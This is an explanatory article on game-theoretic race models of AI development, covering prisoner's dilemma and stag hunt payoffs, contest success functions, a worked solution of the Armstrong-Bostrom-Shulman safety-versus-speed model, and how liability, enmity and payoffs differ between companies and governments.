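# Game-theoretic race models of AI development, and how they differ for firms and states

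## What a race model is and which choices it requires

A race model of AI development is a mathematical game in which each competitor can raise its chance of finishing first by taking less care. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers use such models to work out how much safety competitors will give up for speed, and what might make them give up less. The competitors, or racers, may be companies, governments or unnamed teams. They are usually racing to build a very capable system, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people in every cognitive field.

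Politicians and executives talk about races too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called instead for pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, base a race model on that proposal. A race model can only show what follows from assumptions about what each racer wants and can do, so it cannot show how dangerous AI is. Fairly small changes to those assumptions can reverse the prediction.

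### One table, two games

The simplest race model has two players, A and B. Each picks a strategy, careful or fast, without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to present the case for racing, which they then argue against. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
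|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, so going fast is A's dominant strategy. The game is symmetric, so it is B's dominant strategy too. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

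A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In this table, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to go fast. A game with this ordering of payoffs is called a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

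Exchanging the 3s and the 4s produces a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which being careful together gives each racer 4 and going fast alone gives 3. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful (4 against 3). If B goes fast, A still prefers to go fast (2 against 0). Neither strategy is dominant any more, and the table has two Nash equilibria in which each racer picks one option: both careful, or both fast. The older name, stag hunt, comes from Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all wait for the stag but get nothing if they wait while someone else leaves to chase a rabbit. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) uses both games to describe rivalry between states, and its rankings for the two games differ only in the order of the two best outcomes.

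The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt matters a lot to anyone who wants an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to be careful achieves nothing by itself, because a racer that believes it has even more to gain by going fast. In a stag hunt, a racer that believes the promise wants to be careful too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They conclude that if one state credibly committed to hold back as long as the other did, that would be enough to get the other to join.

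How confident A must be that B will be careful before being careful is A's better choice depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful. With the exchanged numbers, being careful gives A an average payoff of 4p, and going fast gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so being careful is better once p exceeds two thirds. Katzke and Futerman's illustration is also a stag hunt, with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. It requires much less trust, because being careful is better once p exceeds one ninth.

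Jervis's account of cooperation is consistent with this arithmetic. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when joint restraint brings larger gains, when a player loses less if its partner cheats, when cheating brings a smaller reward, when mutual cheating hurts more, or when each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. He thought the main obstacle was fear of being the one left exposed. A starving hunter may chase the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his friends. A government that trusts its counterpart today cannot be sure of the next one, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

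Enforcement can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the prisoner's dilemma in the table included a penalty of 1.5 for going fast, the payoff would be 2.5 for going fast alone and 0.5 for each racer if both went fast. Careful would then be the best reply to careful, while fast would remain the best reply to fast, which makes the game a stag hunt. A penalty above 2 would make careful the dominant strategy. An agreement too weak to stop cheating by itself may therefore still help if the racers also have some reason to trust each other.

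Repeating the game has a similar effect. Jervis points out that when the players of a prisoner's dilemma expect to keep playing indefinitely, cheating is no longer the only rational choice, and much of the reasoning about stag hunts also applies.

Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between economies as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. An older work, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. I think this criticism is fair to the extent that choosing a game's four payoffs by hand mostly determines its result.

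### From effort to a chance of winning

Most race models derive the payoffs instead of assuming them. The usual tool is a contest success function, a rule that turns the efforts of all competitors into each one's chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two forms of it. In the ratio form, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, A's chance of winning is

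$$p_A = \frac{x_A^m}{x_A^m + x_B^m}$$

where x is effort and m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how surely a small lead in performance wins it. Let A put in 60 and B put in 40. If m is 1, A wins 60% of the time. If m is 3, A wins 77% of the time. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe the extremes: as m falls towards zero the contest becomes a lottery that effort cannot influence, and as m grows without limit the larger effort wins for certain.

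In the difference form, only the gap between the efforts counts:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x_A - x_B)}}$$

In the difference form, k sets how strongly effort affects the chance of winning, as m does in the ratio form. With k at 0.04, a lead of 20 gives A a 69% chance of winning, whether the efforts are 60 and 40 or 160 and 140. The ratio form with m at 1 would give A only a 53% chance when the efforts are 160 and 140.

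Hirshleifer showed that the choice between the ratio and difference forms determines whether peace is possible. Suppose both sides put in no effort and split the prize. Under the ratio form, the slightest effort by one side raises its chance of winning from a half to certainty, so joint inactivity can never be an equilibrium. Under the difference form, the same effort raises that chance only slightly. With k at 0.04 and a prize worth 100, both sides staying at zero is an equilibrium, and each expects 50. A modeller who lets effort fall to zero and picks the ratio form has therefore ruled out a complete mutual halt before making any assumptions about AI.

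A contest success function and a chance of disaster are enough to build the two-by-two table from scratch. Take a prize worth 100, a careful racer that works at speed 40, a fast one that works at speed 60, and the ratio form with m at 1. If a careful racer wins, nothing goes wrong. If a fast racer wins, there is some chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The loser gets nothing either way. A racer's average payoffs are then:

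| Chance of disaster if a fast racer wins | Both careful | Fast alone | Both fast | Careful alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 54 | 45 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 18% | 50 | 49.2 | 41 | 40 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 50 | 42 | 35 | 40 | Careful is dominant |

The switches come at one sixth and one fifth. When m rises to 3, they move to about 35% and 54%, because speed then improves the chance of winning much more. Racers therefore accept risks in a more decisive contest that would make them careful in a less decisive one.

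Without the chance of disaster, the payoff would be 50 whether both players were careful or both were fast, so racing makes the pair worse off only because of the disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game in which unsafe play does better than safe play in a single round. Two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, so unsafe play is both tempting and better for the pair. Game theorists call this arrangement Deadlock. But risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so the unsafe pair does worse once the chance of disaster passes about 13%.

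### Patent races and arms races

The mathematics of being first comes largely from the economics of patents. In early models, such as the one in *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm decides once how much to invest in research. A page of notes on that paper, *Loury (1979)* (2010), gives the resulting formula, in which a firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the total research effort multiplied by the chance that anyone has made the discovery by then. If two firms' efforts yield discovery rates of 0.3 and 0.2 a year, the stronger firm has 60% of the effort. The chance that someone succeeds within two years is 63%, so the stronger firm's chance of having won by then is 38%.

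In later models, firms observe and respond to a rival's progress, so one may pre-empt another, overtake it, or become discouraged and slow down. Fudenberg and Koh credit these models to Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987). In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) also studied races between a firm already in the market and a newcomer, which have different reasons for wanting the patent.

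Race models also draw on the theory of arms races. Its central idea is the security dilemma, which Jervis defines as the problem that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. No authority stands above states to enforce a bargain between them. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and he favoured building. Jervis observes that Nicholson never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither would build.

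In a patent race, the loser misses out on the prize and loses what it spent. AI race models add a disaster that can also hurt the losers, as in the basic model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Fudenberg and Koh say this shared danger separates their model from patent race models. The worked example shows its effect if each racer has an existing business worth 50 and a disaster destroys both businesses along with the prize. With m at 1, the prisoner's dilemma then ends at a disaster chance of about 11% instead of 17%, and being careful becomes the dominant strategy at about 14% instead of 20%.

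The prospect of a shared disaster does not always make racers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. When each side can retaliate, waiting keeps the peace, and the more destructive a war would be, the more a state would need to gain to justify striking first. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect a player's decision. In the worked example, a careful racer does reduce the danger, because it sometimes wins. Much of the disagreement between race models comes from different assumptions about whether one racer's restraint makes a disaster less likely.

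### The choices every modeller makes

Anyone who builds a race model has to settle the following, whether or not they notice doing so.

1. Who races, and who pays for a disaster. The racer may be a company that wants profit or a government that wants security. Shared harm falls on every racer, while private harm falls only on the racer that caused it.

2. What losing costs. Some models use absolute payoffs, where a racer cares only about its own gain. Others use relative payoffs, which subtract some weight times the rival's gain; *Some Simple Economics of AGI* does this for rival economies. A related measure is enmity, or how much worse a rival's safe success is for a racer than its own. At an enmity of 1, it is as bad as a disaster. A company that comes second may still have customers, but a government may fear that it will have no say in anything afterwards. For states, this choice goes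 a long way towards deciding between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

3. How many racers there are, and whether more can enter.

4. How far apart they are, and what they know about it. Capability is a racer's ability to develop AI before any speed gained by cutting safety, and the capability gap is the leader's advantage over the next racer. Racers may know the gap exactly, or only their own position, or nothing.

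5. Whether they can change speed. In the simplest models each racer picks its safety level once, from 0 (no care) to 1 (no chance of disaster). Fudenberg and Koh let firms speed up or pause at any moment, which means that a firm can answer what its rival does.

6. Whether racers calculate at all. Nash equilibrium is a natural prediction for players who work out their best replies. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead a population of developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing well, and ask which habits spread.

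## Solving the basic model by hand

Racers in the two-by-two tables could only be careful or fast. The best-known race model lets them choose any amount of care in between, and it can be solved in a few lines of algebra. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set it out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call the work foundational and credit it as the first to formalise a race to the bottom in the development of superintelligence.

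### The setup

Each of n teams has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team's average payoff is therefore

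$$u_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if it wins} \\ (1-e)\,s_{\text{top}} & \text{if it loses} \end{cases}$$

where s_top is the winner's safety level. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study a pledge by AI companies to donate extreme profits. They explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. To find a racer's enmity from payoffs on some other scale, divide what it loses when a rival wins safely by what it loses in a disaster, measuring both from its own safe win. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −3, enmity is one quarter.

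The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Going from full precautions to none always adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that is too little to close most gaps in capability. If μ is 0.1, a team that takes no precautions beats any rival that takes full precautions, however capable the rival is. When μ is near 0, the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

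A team that cuts its safety is more likely to win, but each win is then worth less to it. At an equilibrium, the gain from a very small cut equals the loss. In the symmetric cases below, a team that just overtakes a rival with the same safety level s gets s instead of (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more than losing.

### When nobody knows any capability

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

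Let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. Wherever the best rival's capability lies, the team's own capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so the chance that it falls in the strip of width ε just below is ε/μ. Each win taken this way is worth es, which makes the gain εes/μ. The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n and are now less safe by ε. So the cost is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

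$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both start fully safe. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, it gains about 0.01 from extra wins and loses 0.005 from extra risk, so it is better off. The other team has the same reason to cut. Once both are down to 0.5, the added risk has halved the value of a win. Another cut of 0.01 would then gain only 0.005, which equals the loss, so neither team cuts further.

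### When each team knows its own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability x, but only the probability distribution of the other teams' capabilities. A strategy is then a rule s(x) that assigns a safety level to each capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team still gets a higher score, so the most capable team always wins. A team with capability x therefore beats the other n − 1 teams with probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

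A small cut lets the team overtake rivals that are slightly more capable than it is. How much more capable they can be depends on how fast scores rise with capability. One more unit of capability adds 1 − s′(x) to the score, where s′ is the slope of the rule, so a cut of ε carries the team past rivals with up to ε/(1 − s′) more capability. Its chance of winning goes up by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(n-1)\,x^{n-2}}{(1-s')\,\mu^{n-1}}$$

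and each extra win is again worth es. The cost is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, (x/μ)^(n−1). Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling leaves

$$e\,s\,(n-1) = x\,(1-s')$$

A straight line through zero solves this equation. Putting s = kx gives ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, and therefore

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en-e+1}$$

with full safety for any team whose capability is at least en − e + 1. The denominator is easier to remember as 1 plus enmity times the number of rivals. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability: a team at 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team at 0.2 chooses 0.1.

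To get the chance of disaster, average 1 − s(x) over the capability of the winner, the strongest of n random draws. The result is

$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} & \mu < en-e+1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\,\mu^n} & \mu \ge en-e+1 \end{cases}$$

### When everyone knows every capability

With public information, only the top two teams matter. Let the leader be Δ ahead of the runner-up in capability. The runner-up can win only if it cuts its safety to just below s_top − Δ, and winning would then pay it at most s_top − Δ. Losing pays it (1 − e)s_top. It prefers to lose as long as e × s_top is no more than Δ. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake:

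$$s_{\text{top}} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or full safety if the lead is at least e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. With a lead of 0.02 it chooses 0.04, which makes a disaster almost certain.

If enmity is below 1, there are several equilibria, of which Δ/e is the safest. A runner-up that expects to lose gets the same payoff whatever its own safety level, so it may choose one low enough to tie with a leader whose safety is anywhere from Δ to Δ/e. If ties go to the leader, that leader would lose if it were any more careful. A runner-up has little reason to cut its safety that far, and Armstrong and colleagues consider only the safest equilibrium.

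The average gap between the top two of n random capabilities is μ/(n + 1). Averaging 1 − s_top over all possible gaps gives

$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \mu < e \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \dfrac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} & \mu \ge e \end{cases}$$

The extra term in the lower line corrects for leads longer than e, because a leader cannot be more than fully safe.

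### Five mild rivals and two bitter ones

Setting μ to 1 makes a complete lack of precautions worth as much as the whole range of capability. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 60% | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Private information | 72% | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Public information | 67% | 67% | 42% | 83% |

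Five teams with moderate enmity are at least as dangerous as two teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster. With no information, the risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, which is 2.5 for the five teams and 2 for the two bitter ones. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5, or ten with an enmity of 0.2, would run the same 50% risk as the two bitter teams. Enmity raises the danger because it makes taking a win from a rival more valuable. Extra teams raise it because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, so a team that wins one race in five loses less by cutting safety than a team that wins one in two.

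With private information, a team in a race of five mild rivals sets its safety level at a third of its capability, while a team facing one bitter rival sets it at half. The best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two (5/6 on average, against 2/3), which makes up part of the difference. With public information, the two risks are almost the same. Five teams are closer together in capability than two, so the leader's average advantage is one sixth instead of one third, but enmity in the five-team race is half as strong, so each unit of lead supports twice as much safety.

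Several companies that could tolerate coming second may therefore be as dangerous as two governments that could not. The enmity values of 0.5 and 1 are only illustrations, and what determines enmity between real racers is a separate question. The remedies for the two races differ, though. With no information, merging two of the five teams with enmity 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, while halving the enmity between the two teams with enmity 1 eliminates the risk.

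The teams as a group gain nothing from taking these risks, because the most capable team wins in each information case and would also have won if every team had been fully careful. By Bova and colleagues' formula, a team that does not yet know its place in the race can expect the payoff from a fully careful race multiplied by the winner's average safety level. Each of the two bitter teams would expect 1/2 if both were fully careful, but expects 1/6 with public information.

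### How information changes the danger

In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues write that the danger increases the more teams know about their own capabilities and each other's. The first table only partly supports this. No information is the safest case in every column, but public information is never more dangerous than private information, and it is safer when enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the report that public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low.

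The picture changes as capability becomes more important. For five teams with an enmity of 0.5, the risks are:

| | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 | μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Private information | 72% | 44% | 17% | 1% |
| Public information | 67% | 45% | 33% | 22% |

At μ = 5, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 3. The winner therefore takes risks only if all five teams are below 3, which happens about 8% of the time. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is within 0.5 of it, however capable both are. That happens about 41% of the time. As μ grows, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ under private information, but only in proportion to 1/μ under public information.

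So the harm from public information comes from close races. A leader that knows its rival is close gives up most of its safety, and a leader that knows it is far ahead cannot offset this loss, because it can be no more than fully safe. This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that public information is the less risky kind unless the race is highly decisive.

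Armstrong and colleagues use their result to cautiously suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when capability matters more or enmity is higher. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The model leaves out this effect because it treats enmity as fixed, whatever teams reveal.

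### When more teams make the race safer

Adding teams never lowers the risk when there is no information or public information, but it can when information is private. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. At μ = 5, it is 3% with two teams and just over 1% with five.

Only a team with low capability takes risks under private information, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them has low capability. At low values of μ, the extra competition outweighs this effect, because even the strongest teams cut safety. In the example, the two effects are equal when μ is about 3.8, where the risk has fallen to about 5% in both races. Adding teams therefore lowers the risk only when the race is already fairly safe.

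This effect would also be hard to use. Armstrong and colleagues observe that anyone who split a team in two to exploit it would have to stop the halves from remembering each other's capabilities. They think encouraging groups to merge is usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams. They see few remedies for the danger that comes from a low μ, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

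### What the algebra takes for granted

The highest score always wins in this model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because research involves luck and a weaker competitor sometimes wins. They replace it with the difference form of the contest success function, which approaches the original rule as decisiveness grows without limit.

The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defend this almost by definition, because if a careless team is first to build an AI and it turns out to be disastrous, that team has won the race. This defence works for a disaster that ends the race, but less well for harm that a losing team might cause along the way or by finishing later with a dangerous system of its own. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states affect the chance of disaster, they find that the race becomes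 more dangerous the more that chance depends on the eventual loser's safety.

The disaster is also equally bad for everyone. Bova and colleagues note that it doesn't have to end humanity for this to be true. An accident that led governments to ban the technology completely would also leave every company with nothing from the race. The model doesn't cover an accident that ruins only the company responsible.

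Each team decides once, so no team can slow down after a frightening result or promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams gradually lowering their precautions in response to one another, but they calculate only where that process ends.

Safety is a dial that a team can turn by any amount. Roussel and colleagues give states only two options, to pause with full safety or to race at a safety level of 0.85, because they think that is closer to how governments decide. The change can be tried in the basic model. Take two teams with μ = 1, an enmity of 0.6 and no information about capability. With the dial, the only symmetric equilibrium is a safety level of 0.83. If the teams can choose only 1 or 0.85, their average payoffs are:

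| | B at 1 | B at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| **A at 1** | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.69 |
| **A at 0.85** | 0.69, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.60 |

This is a stag hunt, as it is at any enmity between about 0.46 and 0.69. Above that range the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and below it full safety is the dominant strategy. With the dial, a team at full safety can cut safety very slightly, and at an enmity of 0.6 doing so benefits the team, even though a cut of 0.15 would not. Whether trust can solve the problem therefore depends partly on whether racers can cheat slightly.

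Finally, the model describes each team only by its capability, its safety level and its enmity, which is the same towards every rival. Bova and colleagues call the racers firms and Emery-Xu and colleagues call them states, but both use these three ingredients. The model predicts the same behaviour for a company and a government with the same numbers. Any difference between them has to come from different values of n, e and μ, or from a change to the rules, such as making a disaster worse for one racer than for another.

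## Deciding who the racers are and who pays for a disaster

Many race models would work equally well if "country" replaced "company". Han and colleagues introduce their model with competition between "businesses, nations and regions" and use the same equations for all three. Fudenberg and Koh describe their players as profit-maximising firms, but add in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reuses the game from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment and calls the players companies, although the payoffs are just points for each round and a prize of 100 for the winner.

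Two papers by the economist Li Gan illustrate what has to change in a race model when the racers are governments instead of companies. Both use the same equations for how computing power, capability and safety research produce danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives each company an existing business and a chance at a commercial prize, both of which lose value with every month of delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) replaces these with the value a government puts on survival and the extra value it puts on strategic control. The remedies also change, because a government could impose one speed limit on all its companies, while two governments have to pay for inspections and decide for themselves whether to keep an agreement.

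### What modellers usually assume

In the table, "evidence" means that law, company accounts or history support the entry. "Convention" means that modellers assume the entry because their models need some assumption on that point.

| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Profit (convention) | Survival and strategic control (convention) |
| How far ahead it looks | Indefinitely, but later profits count for less (convention) | To the end of the game, often without discounting (convention) |
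| How much harm it bears | At most what the company is worth (evidence) | Its own citizens' losses (convention) |
| Can it merge? | Yes, if competition law allows it (evidence) | Hardly ever (evidence) |
| Can it leave the race? | Yes, by choice or through bankruptcy (evidence) | Yes, perhaps as part of a bargain (convention) |
| Can someone fine it? | Yes, its government can (evidence) | No authority stands above it (evidence) |
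| Can it use force? | Not legally (evidence) | It can (evidence), and some models assume it would (convention) |

The entries about what racers can do are mostly well supported, but the entries about what they want, which determine the payoffs, are not. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" the values of survival and control in the country model. The company model also depends on assumed numbers, including a discount rate of 3% a year and a prize that makes up half of what the industry has at stake.

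Modellers often leave out well-supported options. For example, the basic model has no mergers during the race, no fines and no force. Adding these would distinguish companies from governments more clearly than relabelling the players does. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, which no company could lawfully threaten. Companies, unlike governments, may need legal permission to slow down together. Gan notes that a common limit on research speed would raise questions under competition law, even if it didn't affect prices.

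### What a company can lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. If the company causes more damage than its assets can cover, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining loss. Economists call a company that could not pay in full judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about legal services that use AI, describes the legal economist Steven Shavell's view that such a company will disregard any liability beyond its assets.

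The number of AI companies in this position depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid, but many startups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, or the investors might have pulled out. Elon Musk, with a fortune of about $374 billion, could have rescued his company xAI, though limited liability means he would not have had to. These companies' finances change quickly, so the list of those that could pay will have changed since then.

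A disaster costing far more than $20 billion would leave even the largest companies unable to pay the full damages. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that a legal cap on liability, like the one for nuclear power, weakens incentives less than it seems to, because a company can't pay more than it has anyway.

Governments have no equivalent limit, and a government may count its citizens' losses as its own, though it may also ignore foreigners' losses. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people, so if either government counted only its own citizens' losses, it would leave out most of the harm from a global disaster.

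### When cutting safety pays

Suppose cutting safety adds 10 percentage points to a racer's chance of winning and 1 point to the chance of disaster. Let V be the value of the prize and L what the racer itself would lose in a disaster. The cut raises the racer's expected winnings by 0.10V and its expected loss by 0.01L, so the racer comes out ahead on average whenever L is less than ten times V.

Suppose a company worth $300 billion is racing for a $100 billion prize. Cutting safety gains it $10 billion on average and costs it $3 billion through the risk of disaster, so it makes the cut. It would do so even if the disaster did $30 trillion of damage, because it cannot lose more than the $300 billion it is worth. For the same reason, no court award after the disaster could deter it. A fine for the cut itself could, because the company would still have the money to pay. The fine would have to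 exceed $7 billion if inspectors caught every cut, or $14 billion if they caught half. Han and colleagues include a simple penalty of this kind, in which an unsafe developer has some chance at each step of being found out and getting nothing for that round.

A government might count $5 trillion of losses among its citizens. If it also values the prize at $100 billion, the cut costs it $50 billion on average and gains it $10 billion, so it refuses. But if it believes that winning would bring a lasting military advantage worth $1 trillion, the gain rises to $100 billion, and it makes the cut even though its loss is about 17 times the company's.

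The same thing happens in Gan's country model. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of control at 4, and assumes that two equal governments split control if both pause or both advance. The first row below gives the resulting payoffs. The other two rows use different values in the same formulas, with the risks and costs unchanged.

| Survival | Control | Both pause | Advance alone | Both advance | Pause alone | Dominant strategy |
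|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Advance |
| 10 | 4 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | Pause |
| 10 | 40 | 26.8 | 39.2 | 17.2 | 7.8 | Advance |

If a government values survival ten times as much as a company does, it pauses regardless of what its rival does. If it also values control ten times as much, it advances instead. A modeller who claims that governments are more careful than companies because they have more to lose therefore has to show that governments don't also have proportionally more to gain.

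Companies also ignore the harm they could do to one another. In Gan's company model, a catastrophe destroys the stakes of all three companies, but each company counts only its own, a third of the total. Gan chose inputs that give racing companies a 75% chance of catastrophe. With those inputs, the chance would fall to 33% if each company counted the harm to all three from its own research, to 12% if instead the prize did not depend on speed, and to 6% if a common rule removed both problems. The two problems multiply each other because a company that counts a third of the harm acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

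Even the common rule maximises only what the companies have at stake, so it leaves out everyone outside the industry. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster harms firms only by ending their profits. They point out that firms could more easily sustain pacing if they counted any of society's losses.

### Is a racer one rational actor?

The calculations so far are for a company that acts like a single person weighing a prize against a loss. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it was not. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout's reason is that the standard account leaves out future profits and everything people want besides money. This is only an intuition,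 but it shows how much a model's predictions depend on whose wishes the payoffs represent.

Anyone modelling OpenAI as one racer in November 2023 would have had to decide whether its payoffs were those of the board, the chief executive, the investors or the staff. That month the board of its non-profit arm tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The threat was credible partly because California does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor.

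These groups can disagree even when they have the same facts. An investment fund that owns equal shares of every racer gains nothing when one takes the prize from another, so any extra danger only hurts it. A founder who owns shares in only one racer may gain a lot if that racer takes the prize. An employee might receive a tiny part of the prize but die in a disaster, a loss the company's accounts don't include.

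A country's AI policy can change when a new administration takes over. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In a model that treats the United States as one racer, this would look like a sudden change in the country's payoffs, even though neither its rival nor the technology had changed.

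The single-actor assumption does little harm when everyone with a say would make the same choice. One way to check is to work out L and V separately for each of them. If all the answers fall on the same side of the ten-to-one line, it doesn't matter who is in charge. If they don't, the model needs a rule for how the racer reaches decisions, which the basic model lacks.

### Companies inside rival countries

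In practice companies race one another under rules set by governments that are themselves racing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the lower of these two levels. Someone above the racers, such as a government or a supplier of computing power, sets the price of compute. Each racer then buys some amount and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

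$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

A racer's chance of winning is its performance p divided by the total performance of all racers. Its safety s is the odds that it causes no disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance that it causes none. A and B measure how productive its safety work and performance work are, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute.

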